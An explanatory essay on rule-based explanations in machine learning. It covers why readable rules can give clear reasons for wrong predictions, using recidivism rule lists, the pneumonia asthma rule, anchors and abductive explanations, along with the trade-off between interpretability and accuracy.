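# Rule-based explanations of wrong predictions, and the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy

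## What a rule-based explanation is and what it can be judged on

A rule-based (or symbolic) explanation gives a reason for a prediction as an if-then rule, in which conditions on named features lead to a label. Predictive models sort loan applicants into likely defaulters and likely repayers, or patients into sick and healthy, and the people affected often want to know why. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) describes two other kinds of explanation, a weight for each feature and a set of similar past cases.

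An invented lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers. One of its rules predicts "will default" for any applicant with at least two missed payments and an income under 20,000, and the lender refuses those applicants. In the records, 100 borrowers meet both conditions, of whom 85 defaulted and 15 repaid. If the lender had applied the rule to these borrowers, it would have refused all 100 and given each the same two conditions as the reason, in the same words. For the 15 who repaid, the explanation would have been clear, the conditions true, and the refusal a correct application of the rule, but the refusal would still have been a mistake.

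Two questions follow. If a wrong label can come with a reason as clear as any right label gets, what is the reason evidence of? And since the lender could instead use a more complicated model that nobody can read, how much accuracy, if any, is it worth giving up to have a readable rule at all? (Researchers dispute whether there is usually much to give up.)

### Rules, rule lists and trees

A rule consists of one or more conditions and a label. Guidotti and colleagues give each condition the value 1 if the case meets it and 0 if not. A case meets a rule with *q* conditions when these values add up to *q*, which means that every condition holds. A case that doesn't meet the rule can still have the same label. For example, a rule may predict default for people with low incomes, but many people with high incomes default too.

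Coverage and precision describe how a rule performs. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions, which for the loan rule is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. Rule precision is the share of those covered cases that have the label the rule gives, which here is 85 out of 100, or 0.85. Precision depends on which labels it is measured against. Suppose the rule summarises another model that makes the lender's decisions, and that model predicts default for 97 of the 100 covered borrowers. The rule's precision would then be 0.97 against the model's labels and still 0.85 against the true ones.

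Work on rule learning often calls a rule's precision its "confidence", and the minimum required can be low. *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) used two methods to generate rules to show to people. One method accepted any rule with a confidence of at least 0.5, so a rule could be wrong about half its cases and still qualify. Most of the rules it produced had a confidence of 1.0, except in a dataset about films. But even perfect confidence means little when a rule covers very few cases. The same method accepted rules that held for as little as 1% of the cases, which in one dataset of 230 cities is two or three cities.

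Models seldom consist of a single rule, and two rules that cover the same applicant can disagree. Some models settle this by a vote among the rules. A rule list settles it by order: the first rule that applies decides the label, and a default at the end catches everyone left over. The lender's list might be:

1. If the applicant has at least two missed payments and an income under 20,000, refuse.
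2. Otherwise, if the loan is more than three times the applicant's income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, lend.

An applicant who is refused under the second rule did not match the first. The full reason for the refusal therefore includes not matching the first rule as well as matching the second.

A decision tree arranges conditions as branching questions, and each path from the first question (the root) to a final label (a leaf) is a rule. Exactly one path fits any given case, so no vote between rules is needed. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a small tree for synthetic Covid-19 data. Their patient has an exhaled carbon monoxide level of 0.064 on a standardised scale, which meets the first condition (at most 0.324), and a lung capacity of −1.568, which meets the next (at most −1.02). The path ends at "no Covid", which is correct. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the whole set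 of rules is the model, while the one rule that fires is the explanation of a single prediction.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

If the lender decides by running the three-line list, the model is interpretable because a person can read the model itself, and the explanation is part of the model. A black-box model, such as a large ensemble of trees or a neural network, is too complex to read this way. A post-hoc explanation is a reason for the black box's output that a second procedure produces afterwards.

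The features also need to be readable. An applicant can understand a condition on income, but nobody can make sense of a condition on the brightness of one pixel in a photograph, so rules about images need an earlier step that turns pixels into named things.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against assuming that readable models explain their predictions truthfully. They call inherent interpretability a claim that someone has to verify, and cite attention mechanisms, a component of neural language models that many researchers had treated as readable until later work cast doubt on it. A short rule list is easy to check, because anyone can run it by hand and see whether the same label comes out. The usual check for a post-hoc rule list is fidelity, the share of cases on which the extracted rules and the black box give the same label. Fidelity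 measures agreement about labels, and treating it as agreement about reasons requires the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

### Four separate questions

Someone with an explanation in hand can ask four different things, and each takes a different kind of evidence to answer.

| Question | How to find out | A case where the answer parts from the others |
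|---|---|---|
| Coherence: is the explanation consistent, and do its conditions lead to the stated label? | Read it against the case file | A letter cites "income under 20,000" to an applicant who earns 30,000. The applicant later defaults at another bank, so the label was right. |
| Faithfulness: does it describe what the model actually did? | Inspect or probe the model | A black box refuses because of a postcode. A post-hoc tool cites the missed payments, which are real and convincing. |
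| Plausibility: does it convince people? | Ask them | A readable model refuses everyone who applies on an odd-numbered day. The letter states this accurately, the applicant would have defaulted, and nobody accepts the reason. |
| Correctness: does the predicted label match the true one? | Wait for the outcome | The loan rule fires on one of the 15 who would have repaid. |

An explanation can be excellent even when the prediction it explains is wrong. In their advice on testing, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against scoring faithfulness by the labels or reasons people think a model should have given, because we should be able to interpret its wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. On that view, an explanation method succeeds when it gives a clear, accurate account of a mistake.

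Plausibility is the criterion most easily mistaken for the others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call an interpretation plausible if it convinces people of the model's prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is faithful. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), gives nearly the same definition. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. Their example is a group of rules that all predict the quality of life in a city well. Users gave high ratings to the rule that a city scores high if many events take place there. They gave low ratings to a rule with the same conclusion for cities with at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations. The second rule also predicts well and is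 easy to follow, but people don't find it a satisfying reason.

Guidotti and colleagues give another example, apparently by accident. One of their illustrative rules for the synthetic Covid data predicts the disease when lung capacity is *above* a threshold, and it labels the example patient correctly. A doctor would expect the reverse, and in the paper's sample table the infected patients have lower capacity.

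Good results from users don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its reading of a text by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct outputs. The highlights therefore carry information about whether an output is correct, even though they are unrelated to how the model reached it.

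Conversely, an explanation can pass the standard test of faithfulness and still mislead. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg consider a classifier with two parts. The first picks words out of a film review, and the second predicts the label from those words only. In an invented example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but expresses disappointment that it is so short. The first part chooses what to pass on based on the word "Iran", which in this example goes with negative reviews, but the word it passes on is "disappointed". The second part received only that word, so the highlight is faithful by the usual criterion. The negative label is wrong, and a reader would attribute it to an innocent overreaction to "disappointed" rather than to the mention of Iran.

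There is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

"Coherence" has several meanings in this literature. In the narrow sense used in the table, a program can check it without knowing anything about the world. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), a scoring scheme for written explanations, also separates coherence from plausibility. It requires every good explanation to be coherent, but requires plausibility only when the explanation offers evidence. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) uses "coherence" to mean that further observations of the model do not contradict the picture in the reader's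 head.

### Valid arguments and sound ones

Logicians have an older pair of words that covers part of this ground. By the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The loan explanation, written out as an argument, goes like this:

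- Everyone with at least two missed payments and an income under 20,000 defaults.
- This applicant has three missed payments and earns 18,000.
- So this applicant will default.

The argument is valid, which is roughly what coherence means. But it is unsound for every applicant who receives it, including those who would in fact default, because the lender's records contain 15 counterexamples to its first premise. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the label can be correct even when the reason given for it is not.

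The lender could correct the first line by weakening it to "85 in 100 such people default". Both premises would then be true, but the conclusion would no longer follow with certainty. The argument would be inductive, which Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* describes as having premises that provide only some grounds for the conclusion. Any rule with a precision below 1 for the true label also gives only some grounds for its conclusion, but the if-then wording hides this.

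The second line can fail as well. Jacovi and colleagues describe a self-driving car with debris over its camera. The car's software reads a 20 km/h sign as 50, applies the rule to stay at or below the limit, and drives at 50. The rule is correct, but the fact the software applies it to is false.

This scheme does not assess faithfulness or plausibility. Validity depends only on the argument as written, regardless of who or what produced it or whether it persuades anyone.

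### What a trace of fired rules shows

Computer programs were already using rules to explain their conclusions in the 1970s. MYCIN, an expert system (a program built from rules that human specialists supply) that advised doctors on infections, had a command that displayed the rule under consideration. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the command began as a debugging aid, and the team later translated the rules into English for physicians. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the later version, in which a doctor could type WHY or HOW to see the chain of rules in use. Under one rule, a negative gram stain and a round shape are "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" of the bacterium *Neisseria*. If the doctor asked HOW about the gram stain, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

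Such a trace shows how the program reached its conclusion, not that the rules are true. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, but MYCIN's rules do not include this reason. Readers also cannot treat the certainty figures as rule precision, because Clancey found that the figures in rules about causes mixed probability with a judgment of how much it mattered to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment.

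Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared such programs to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, and built a system that recorded the medical reasoning behind its own code. This record gives a doctor more reasoning to examine and dispute, though that reasoning may be mistaken. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled the hope that such background would objectively document why a rule is correct. He had come to see it as a design rationale, which helps later readers understand why someone wrote the rule and improve it, but does not prove whether the rule is right.

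## Why a readable rule model gives clear reasons for wrong labels

In a rule-based model, the rules that produce a label are the real reason for it, even when the label is wrong. Wrong labels have several causes, some much easier to fix than others.

### Exceptions to a good rule

CORELS is an algorithm that finds short rule lists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran it on records that the news organisation ProPublica had published about defendants in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. A typical result was:

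1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

error + λ*K*

where "error" is the share of training records that the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules (not counting the default) and λ is a penalty for each rule. Here λ was 0.005, so an extra rule pays for itself only if it removes errors on more than 0.5% of the training records, or about 31 of 6,217 people. Each rule gets whichever label is more common among the people it is the first to cover. Everyone in the minority gets that label too, so the list is already wrong about some of the people whose records went into it.

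There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, but the algorithm can rule out many at once because later rules can't change the labels that earlier rules have given. If a list's opening rules make so many mistakes that their errors and penalties alone match the score of the best complete list found so far, no continuation can beat that best list, so the program discards them all. When no lists remain to check, the best one found is provably optimal, but only for the same training records and among lists made from the same candidate conditions (about 122 of them, each combining at most two features).

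A 19-year-old man with no prior offences meets the first rule, so the list predicts a new charge. The full explanation is that he is male and aged 18 to 20. If he is not charged within two years, the label was wrong, even though both conditions in the explanation are true. A 19-year-old woman with the same record would reach the default and get the opposite label.

Mistakes like this are common. Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 records into ten parts and tested each list on the part left out of its training. Mean accuracy was 0.665, so about one person in three got a faithful, readable reason for a wrong prediction. Predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score for defendants that draws on more than 130 questions, had a mean accuracy of 0.660 on the same people when the researchers counted medium and high scores as predictions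 of a new charge. The gap is much smaller than the standard deviation across test sets, which was about 0.018, so using the readable list instead of COMPAS made little difference to accuracy here.

The label a person gets can also depend on which records were in the training set. In seven of the ten rounds, the optimal list was the one above or very close to it. In the other three, it had an extra rule that predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore get "no new charge" from one list and "new charge" from the other. One of those labels must be wrong, yet each comes with a clear reason from a list that is provably optimal for its training records.

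Among people who faced no new charge, both the rule lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted one much more often for black defendants than for white defendants. None of the rules uses race, but they do use age and past crimes, and Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in these data tended to be younger and to have longer records (4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6). Someone reading the explanations one at a time would see only ages, sexes and numbers of offences, so they could not notice the pattern.

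A rule may even be wrong more often than it is right. Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS on 325,800 New York police stops in which officers suspected a weapon and frisked or searched the person. Officers found a weapon in about 3.3% of these stops. A model that never predicted a weapon would be right about 97% of the time but useless, so the researchers resampled the training data to correct the imbalance. If resampling makes the two labels equally common, a rule can predict "weapon" even when officers found one in barely more than 3.3% of the stops it covers. One of the resulting lists begins by predicting a weapon whenever the officer's reason for the stop was a suspicious object, which is a clear reason but could still be wrong for most of the people it covers.

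### When the only reason is that no rule applied

Every prediction of "no new charge" in the Broward County list comes from its last line, which applies when none of the three rules above it do. A 60-year-old with a clean record and a 23-year-old with three prior offences therefore get the same label for the same reason, even though the 23-year-old is only one year too old for the second rule and one offence short of the third. Most readers would feel much less sure about the prediction for the 23-year-old.

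*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) describes the default label as typically the majority class. CORELS uses the majority class among the people left over after the other rules have been applied. To give a proper reason for a default label, someone would have to list every rule that did not apply and say which condition the person did not meet, which is manageable with three rules but not with two hundred.

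Some designers choose the default by the cost of a mistake instead. In the 1990s a team in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, learned rules that labelled patients "low risk" or "high risk" of dying. A patient whom no rule covered got "high risk", because sending home someone who then dies is much worse than an unnecessary hospital stay. The researchers varied how many times worse the program should count it, and tested the resulting models on 4,352 patients. Three of the settings came out like this:

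| Cost of a wrong "low risk", relative to a wrong "high risk" | Labelled low risk but died | Labelled high risk but survived | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 422 | 18 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 88 | 1,063 | 0.736 |
| 30 | 15 | 2,395 | 0.446 |

The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" patients to die, and the rules achieved this at a cost ratio of 30. At that setting the model was wrong about more than half of all patients. It labelled 2,831 patients high risk, and 85% of them survived. The explanation for one of these survivors might be a specific rule, such as a systolic blood pressure below 60, or only that no rule fired. Either way, the patient would not learn that the designers had accepted many such mistakes to avoid labelling patients who would die as low risk.

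### Rules that disagree and conditions that make no difference

When two rules in a rule list conflict, the earlier one decides the label, and the explanation may not show the conflict. Aïvodji and colleagues print a list that predicts whether someone has a high or a low salary. Its second rule predicts "low" for anyone who is single, and its fourth predicts "high" for anyone with a master's degree or a doctorate. For a single person with a doctorate and no large capital gains, the program never reaches the fourth rule, so it predicts "low" and gives being single as the reason.

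In an unordered rule set, several rules can fire at once. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call it negative overlap when two rules with different labels can both fire on the same possible case. Their toy example includes these two:

- If salary is above 0, size is not 140, age is above 10, colour is blue and weight is above 80, predict 1.
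- If size is above 120 and weight is below 85, predict 0.

An adult with a salary, a size of 130, a weight of 82 and the colour blue meets both rules, so the model needs a way to break the tie.

The pneumonia rules did it with a weighted vote. If two rules predicted high risk and three predicted low risk, the side with the greater total strength won. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, report that these models had between 90 and 427 rules each. A doctor who sees one rule from the winning side has a true account of part of the vote. But another patient could meet the same rule and get the opposite label, because stronger rules fired against it. The rule on its own is therefore not enough to fix the label. (A minimal set of feature values that provably is enough is called an abductive explanation. Siala and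 colleagues prove that a reader can take one straight from the fired rule if the rule set has no negative overlap and no redundant conditions.)

A condition is redundant if deleting it would not change the label the rules assign to any case. In the toy example, only people aged 18 or over have a salary, so "age is above 10" adds nothing to a rule that already requires a salary. Siala and colleagues call this local redundancy, because the rest of the same rule makes the condition unnecessary. They use the term global redundancy for conditions like "size is not 140", which is unnecessary because a different rule already predicts 1 for everyone who has a salary and a size of 140.

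Redundant conditions mislead people about what determined their label, even though they don't make the label wrong. Someone with a weight of 88 who gets the label 1 under the first rule might read "size is not 140" and object that their size is 140. Even if they proved it, the label would stay the same.

Both problems are common in models from standard software. Siala and colleagues trained rule sets with two tools, Orange, a general data-mining toolkit, and Boomer. Among pairs of rules with different labels, about half overlapped in the Orange rule sets and 99% in the Boomer ones. Boomer's rules overlap by design because it uses boosting, which adds up the contributions of many weak rules to make a strong model. Its rule sets were right about 95% of the time on test data, against 71% for Orange, though the two tools worked on different datasets. The overlap figures count any pair of rules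 that could conflict on some possible input. They don't measure how many real people have two conflicting rules apply to them, which could be far fewer.

Decision trees have no negative overlap, but their paths contain many unnecessary conditions. Siala and colleagues trained 196 classification trees with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Their analysis timed out on 21 trees, and each of the other 175 had at least one globally redundant condition. On average, a third of the conditions in those 175 trees were globally redundant. For a tool that searches for the best possible tree instead of choosing one split at a time, the average was 10% among the trees that had any redundant conditions.

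### The asthma rule

A rule can fit the records well and still be dangerous to act on. The best-known example comes from the Pittsburgh pneumonia project. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a rule learner trained on one of the project's datasets produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. But asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for patients who stay out of hospital.

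The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The patient features available to the models included asthma but not intensive care, so a model could not attribute the low death rate to the treatment.

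A doctor might use this rule to decide whom to send home. If a patient has asthma, the rule gives the label "low risk". But a patient who goes home because of that label loses the intensive care that made the rule true.

Ambrosino and colleagues had anticipated the general problem. Their 14,199 patients had all been in hospital, so they were careful to describe their labels as low and high risk of death *in hospital*. They also listed as a limitation the model's assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home, and they planned to check this against data that included outpatients.

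AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, describes the pattern behind the rule as not necessarily right or wrong, and mentions insurance companies. An insurer could use the rule as it stands to forecast deaths under the usual care, but using it to decide who gets that care would be a mistake.

The project compared the rules with seven other methods, including neural networks and logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. The size of the accuracy gap depends on the measure. Cooper and colleagues used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then calculated the error rate as the share of those patients who died. Whether they selected 10% of patients or 60%, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. But the error rates were very low, under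 1.5% when about 30% of patients were selected, so a gap of less than a point could still be large in proportion.

Caruana and colleagues use a different measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients the neural networks led by about 0.02. The rules were also less accurate than the neural networks.

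The team nevertheless decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could correct that by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive value. The neural networks could be repaired too, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients or without the asthma feature. But the team worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of the same kind that nobody knew to look for. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women also receive aggressive treatment for pneumonia, so a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

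Later work suggests that the team was right to worry. Two decades on, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model to data from the 14,199 patients. It adds up separate risk curves for each feature rather than applying rules, so a person can inspect the features one at a time. The most accurate version also included ten pairs of features and had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a large ensemble of trees. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

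The 1990s team had not noticed the patterns involving chest pain and heart disease. According to the AAAS abstract, the rule learner had produced no rule about either condition, although the researchers now believe that the neural network had learned both patterns. The team used the readable rules to infer what the neural network might have learned from the same data, and found only one of the problems this way.

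### Bad luck or a bad rule

The 19-year-old who stays out of trouble and the asthma patient whom a doctor sends home both get a true, readable reason for a label that turns out badly. In the first case, the error may be only noise. Suppose ten people match on every condition that the rules can use, and six of them face a new charge. Any rule list has to give all ten the same label, so it gets at least four of them wrong. Angelino and colleagues use this minimum number of errors as a lower bound in their search. Rearranging the rules cannot reduce the errors below that minimum, though adding a feature that distinguishes among the ten people might.

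The explanation looks the same whether noise or a bad rule caused the error, so telling them apart requires other evidence. For the 19-year-old, it's enough to check what proportion of the men aged 18 to 20 in the records faced a new charge. That proportion is the rule's precision for the true label, and it shows roughly how often to expect an exception.

Counting cases doesn't reveal the problem with the asthma rule, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and got the same care. The rule would pass the test, and more records of the same kind would only make it look better established. Records of asthma patients treated at home would show whether the rule holds without hospital care, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect such data. People noticed the error because the rule contradicted what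 they already knew about asthma.

Someone had to be able to read the asthma rule to find the mistake. The repair was then simple, because removing one rule from a rule set leaves the others unchanged. In the later model, a doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The repaired model would probably score slightly worse on the hospital records, because asthma was associated with survival in those records. Anyone who compared the two versions by test accuracy alone would therefore have a reason to restore the bad rule.

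Misleading rules are much harder to catch by reading them when they fit what doctors expect. In the pneumonia data, for example, a low reading on a blood test called BUN goes with a low risk of death, which makes medical sense because high readings can indicate kidney damage or heart failure. But most patients had a recorded value of zero, which meant that nobody had measured their BUN or that someone had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues think that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who appear healthy. The rule "if BUN is low, predict low risk" would therefore look medically sound, even though its predictions for most of the patients it covered would really reflect a doctor's first impression.

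## What is guaranteed when rules are extracted from a black-box model

People could spot the asthma rule because a rule learner had printed it. A black box has no rules to read, so a second program has to produce one for each decision. Some of these programs attach a guarantee to the rule, such as a precision of 0.97 or even a logical proof. The guarantee is about which label the model gives when the rule applies, and that label may be wrong.

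### Anchors

An anchor is a rule whose matching inputs nearly all get the same label from the model, whatever values their other features have. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published the method in 2018. Suppose a lender's black box rejects an applicant who has three missed payments and an income of 18,000. To test the rule "at least two missed payments and an income under 20,000", the program generates applicants who meet both conditions but vary in other details, such as age, postcode and loan size, and runs the black box on each one. If the black box rejects 970 out of 1,000, the rule's estimated precision is 0.97.

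*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, defines the precision of a rule *r* for a case *x* in this way:

precision(*r*) = the probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), for a random perturbed case *z* that meets *r*

Here *f* is the model, and *f*(*x*) is the label it gave to the case in question. The program can only estimate this probability from a sample, which may be unrepresentative. The definition in *MAnchors* (2025) therefore requires the rule's precision to reach a threshold τ, for example 0.95, with probability at least 1 − δ. Among the rules that meet this requirement, the anchor is the one with the greatest coverage.

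There are too many combinations of conditions to test them all. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the search adds one condition at a time and keeps the best few candidates at each step. For text, the conditions are words that must appear. *A Sea of Words* (2022) shows a restaurant review that a model labelled positive, with a four-word anchor that has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

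The definition does not use the true label. According to the survey, it can't, because if precision compared the rule with the true labels, the anchor would be the same whatever the model did, and would be a rule about restaurants instead of an explanation of the model. But leaving out the true label also means that a sarcastic review the model wrongly labels positive can get an anchor with a precision of 0.97, just as a sincere one can.

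The figure also depends on how the program generates its cases. If it varies each feature separately, it may produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work history, and the black box's behaviour on such cases is weak evidence of how it behaves on real applicants. *GANchors* (2019) makes this criticism of the original method for images, where the perturbed pictures do not resemble the training images. It uses a generative model to produce more realistic pictures.

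### From agreement with the model to agreement with the truth

How often does an anchor match the true label? Suppose 1,000 real applicants meet its conditions. The black box gives 950 of them the label in the rule, and its own label is right for 800. With only two possible labels, whenever the rule and the model disagree, one of them must be right. The answer therefore depends on the 50 applicants they disagree about:

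- If the model is wrong about all 50, the rule is right about them. It matches the true label for 800 + 50 = 850 applicants, or 85%.
- If the model is right about all 50, the rule is wrong about them. It matches the true label for 800 − 50 = 750 applicants, or 75%.

Any accuracy in between is possible. If the model is right on 80% of the 50, as it is on the whole group, the rule loses 40 correct labels and gains 10, so its accuracy is 77%.

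If the model's accuracy in the region is *p* and the rule disagrees with it on a share *e* of the cases, the rule's precision for the true label lies between *p* − *e* and *p* + *e* (provided *e* is no larger than either *p* or 1 − *p*). For example, if the model is right 80% of the time in the region, an anchor that agrees with it 99% of the time is right between 79% and 81% of the time. Making the anchor agree with the model more often brings its precision closer to the model's accuracy, which may be high or low.

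Both percentages in this calculation must come from the same real applicants. The program's invented applicants have no true labels, because nobody lent them money, so a lender has to check its records to find out how often the model is right in the region.

### Minimal conditions with a proof

An anchor allows exceptions. At a precision of 0.97, three in every hundred invented applicants who meet its conditions get the opposite label. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) argues that explanations without a formal guarantee are useless in practice because the same explanation can fit both an approved loan and a declined one.

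An abductive explanation has no exceptions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, define it in two steps. Take a case *v* and a set *S* of its features. The set is sufficient if, for every possible case *x*:

if *x* has the same value as *v* on every feature in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*)

The set is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is. A simple deletion algorithm finds one:

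1. Start with all the feature values of the case.
2. Take one value out, and check whether any possible case that matches the remaining values gets a different label.
3. If no such case exists, leave the value out for good. If one does, put the value back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other values in turn.

One pass is enough because removing more values only lets in more cases, so a value needed early on to exclude a counterexample is still needed at the end.

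Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. It has four features with two values each: the author is known or unknown, the book is new or a follow-up, the book is long or short, and the person is at home or at work. The tree predicts "skip" for every long book and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "read" for everything else.

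Take a short new book by a known author, with the person at work. The tree predicts "read". Suppose that the person actually skips it, so the prediction is wrong. The algorithm runs like this:

| Value taken out | Values still fixed | Can the tree predict "skip"? | What happens to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known author | New, short, at work | No | Stays out |
| New | Short, at work | Yes, for a follow-up by an unknown author | Goes back |
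| Short | New, at work | Yes, for a long book | Goes back |
| At work | New, short | No | Stays out |

The explanation is that the book is new and short. Anyone can check the proof by confirming that the tree predicts "read" for all four remaining combinations of author and place. The person actually skipped the book, but the algorithm never used that fact. It would have gone through the same steps and reached the same explanation if the person had read the book.

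The algorithm reaches a different explanation if it tries dropping "new" first. It then finds that a short book by a known author always gets "read", whether it is new or a follow-up, so the explanation is that the book is short and the author is known. Ignatiev and colleagues state that "new and short" is the only abductive explanation for this case, but the second one also meets their definition. The wrong prediction therefore has two proofs, and the order of the steps determines which one the reader gets.

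If experts can miss an explanation in a tree this small, most readers probably will too. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that even models considered readable need a program to explain them. In one of their rule lists, the rule that fires has conditions on features 2, 4 and 6, but the abductive explanation consists of features 3, 4 and 6. Feature 2 makes no difference because a later rule would give the same label without it. Feature 3 is needed because a different value could trigger an earlier rule with the opposite label.

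Checking every combination works for four features, but 50 free yes-or-no features have about a million billion combinations. For larger problems, researchers use a solver, a program that finds a solution to a set of logical formulas or proves that none exists. They write each path through each tree as a formula, then add the feature values that are still fixed and the condition that the label is different. If the solver proves that no solution exists, there is no counterexample.

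Papers in this field call such explanations "correct", meaning that they describe the model accurately. The rule always agrees with the model, so its precision for the true label equals the model's accuracy in the region. For example, if the tree is right about 80% of short new books, the rule is also right about 80% of them.

The proof covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur. A condition may therefore stay in an explanation only because it excludes an impossible person, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work history. Marques-Silva describes research on restricting the proof to inputs that can occur.

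### Cases the model is sure about and cases it is not

An abductive explanation guarantees the model's label but not its confidence in that label. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) illustrates this with two iris flowers. Both have petals 1.4 long and 0.2 wide, and a hypothetical model labels both *setosa*. The petal measurements are a valid abductive explanation for both labels. But the model gives the first flower a 2% chance of being another species and the second a 49% chance. Someone reading the explanation for the second flower could not tell that the model had almost given it a different label.

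Chagas and colleagues measure the problem by finding the model's lowest confidence across all possible cases that meet the explanation, which they call the minimum confidence threshold. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its label, not the precision of a rule. A solver computes the threshold by searching for the case closest to the point where the label would change.

A small change to the deletion algorithm lets the user set a minimum confidence for the model's prediction. The algorithm then removes a value from the explanation only if the model still reaches that minimum in every case that meets the remaining conditions. The minimum can't be higher than the model's confidence in the case being explained, because that case also meets the conditions.

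In tests on boosted trees, using four public datasets and 100 cases from each class, ordinary abductive explanations guaranteed very little confidence. For one class in Spambase, an email dataset, the model's average confidence in the explained cases was 0.92, but the explanations guaranteed only 0.52 on average, barely above chance. With the strictest setting, the guarantee rose to 0.89 and the explanations grew from about 13 features to 19, out of 57.

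Some explanations changed in content more than in length. In Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, the model was 98% confident about one person. The ordinary explanation had five features, including age and occupation, and guaranteed a confidence of only 0.51. The new one had six features and guaranteed 0.89, but it left out age and occupation, so the person would have received a noticeably different reason for the same label. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and the class, the team found an explanation with a stronger guarantee and no extra features.

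The low guarantees may look worse than they are, because the solver searches for the worst possible case, which may never occur. A more basic limit is that the confidence comes from the model itself, and a model can be very confident in a wrong label. The experiments did not test whether the models were right 90% of the time when they were 90% confident. For the book that the person skipped, a confidence-aware explanation could show that the model predicts "read" with high confidence for every short new book, even though that prediction is wrong for this one.

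### Copying the labels without the reasons

Anchors and abductive explanations explain one prediction at a time. A surrogate is a readable model that stands in for the whole black box and is usually trained to copy its labels. It comes with no proof, and people usually judge it by its fidelity to those labels.

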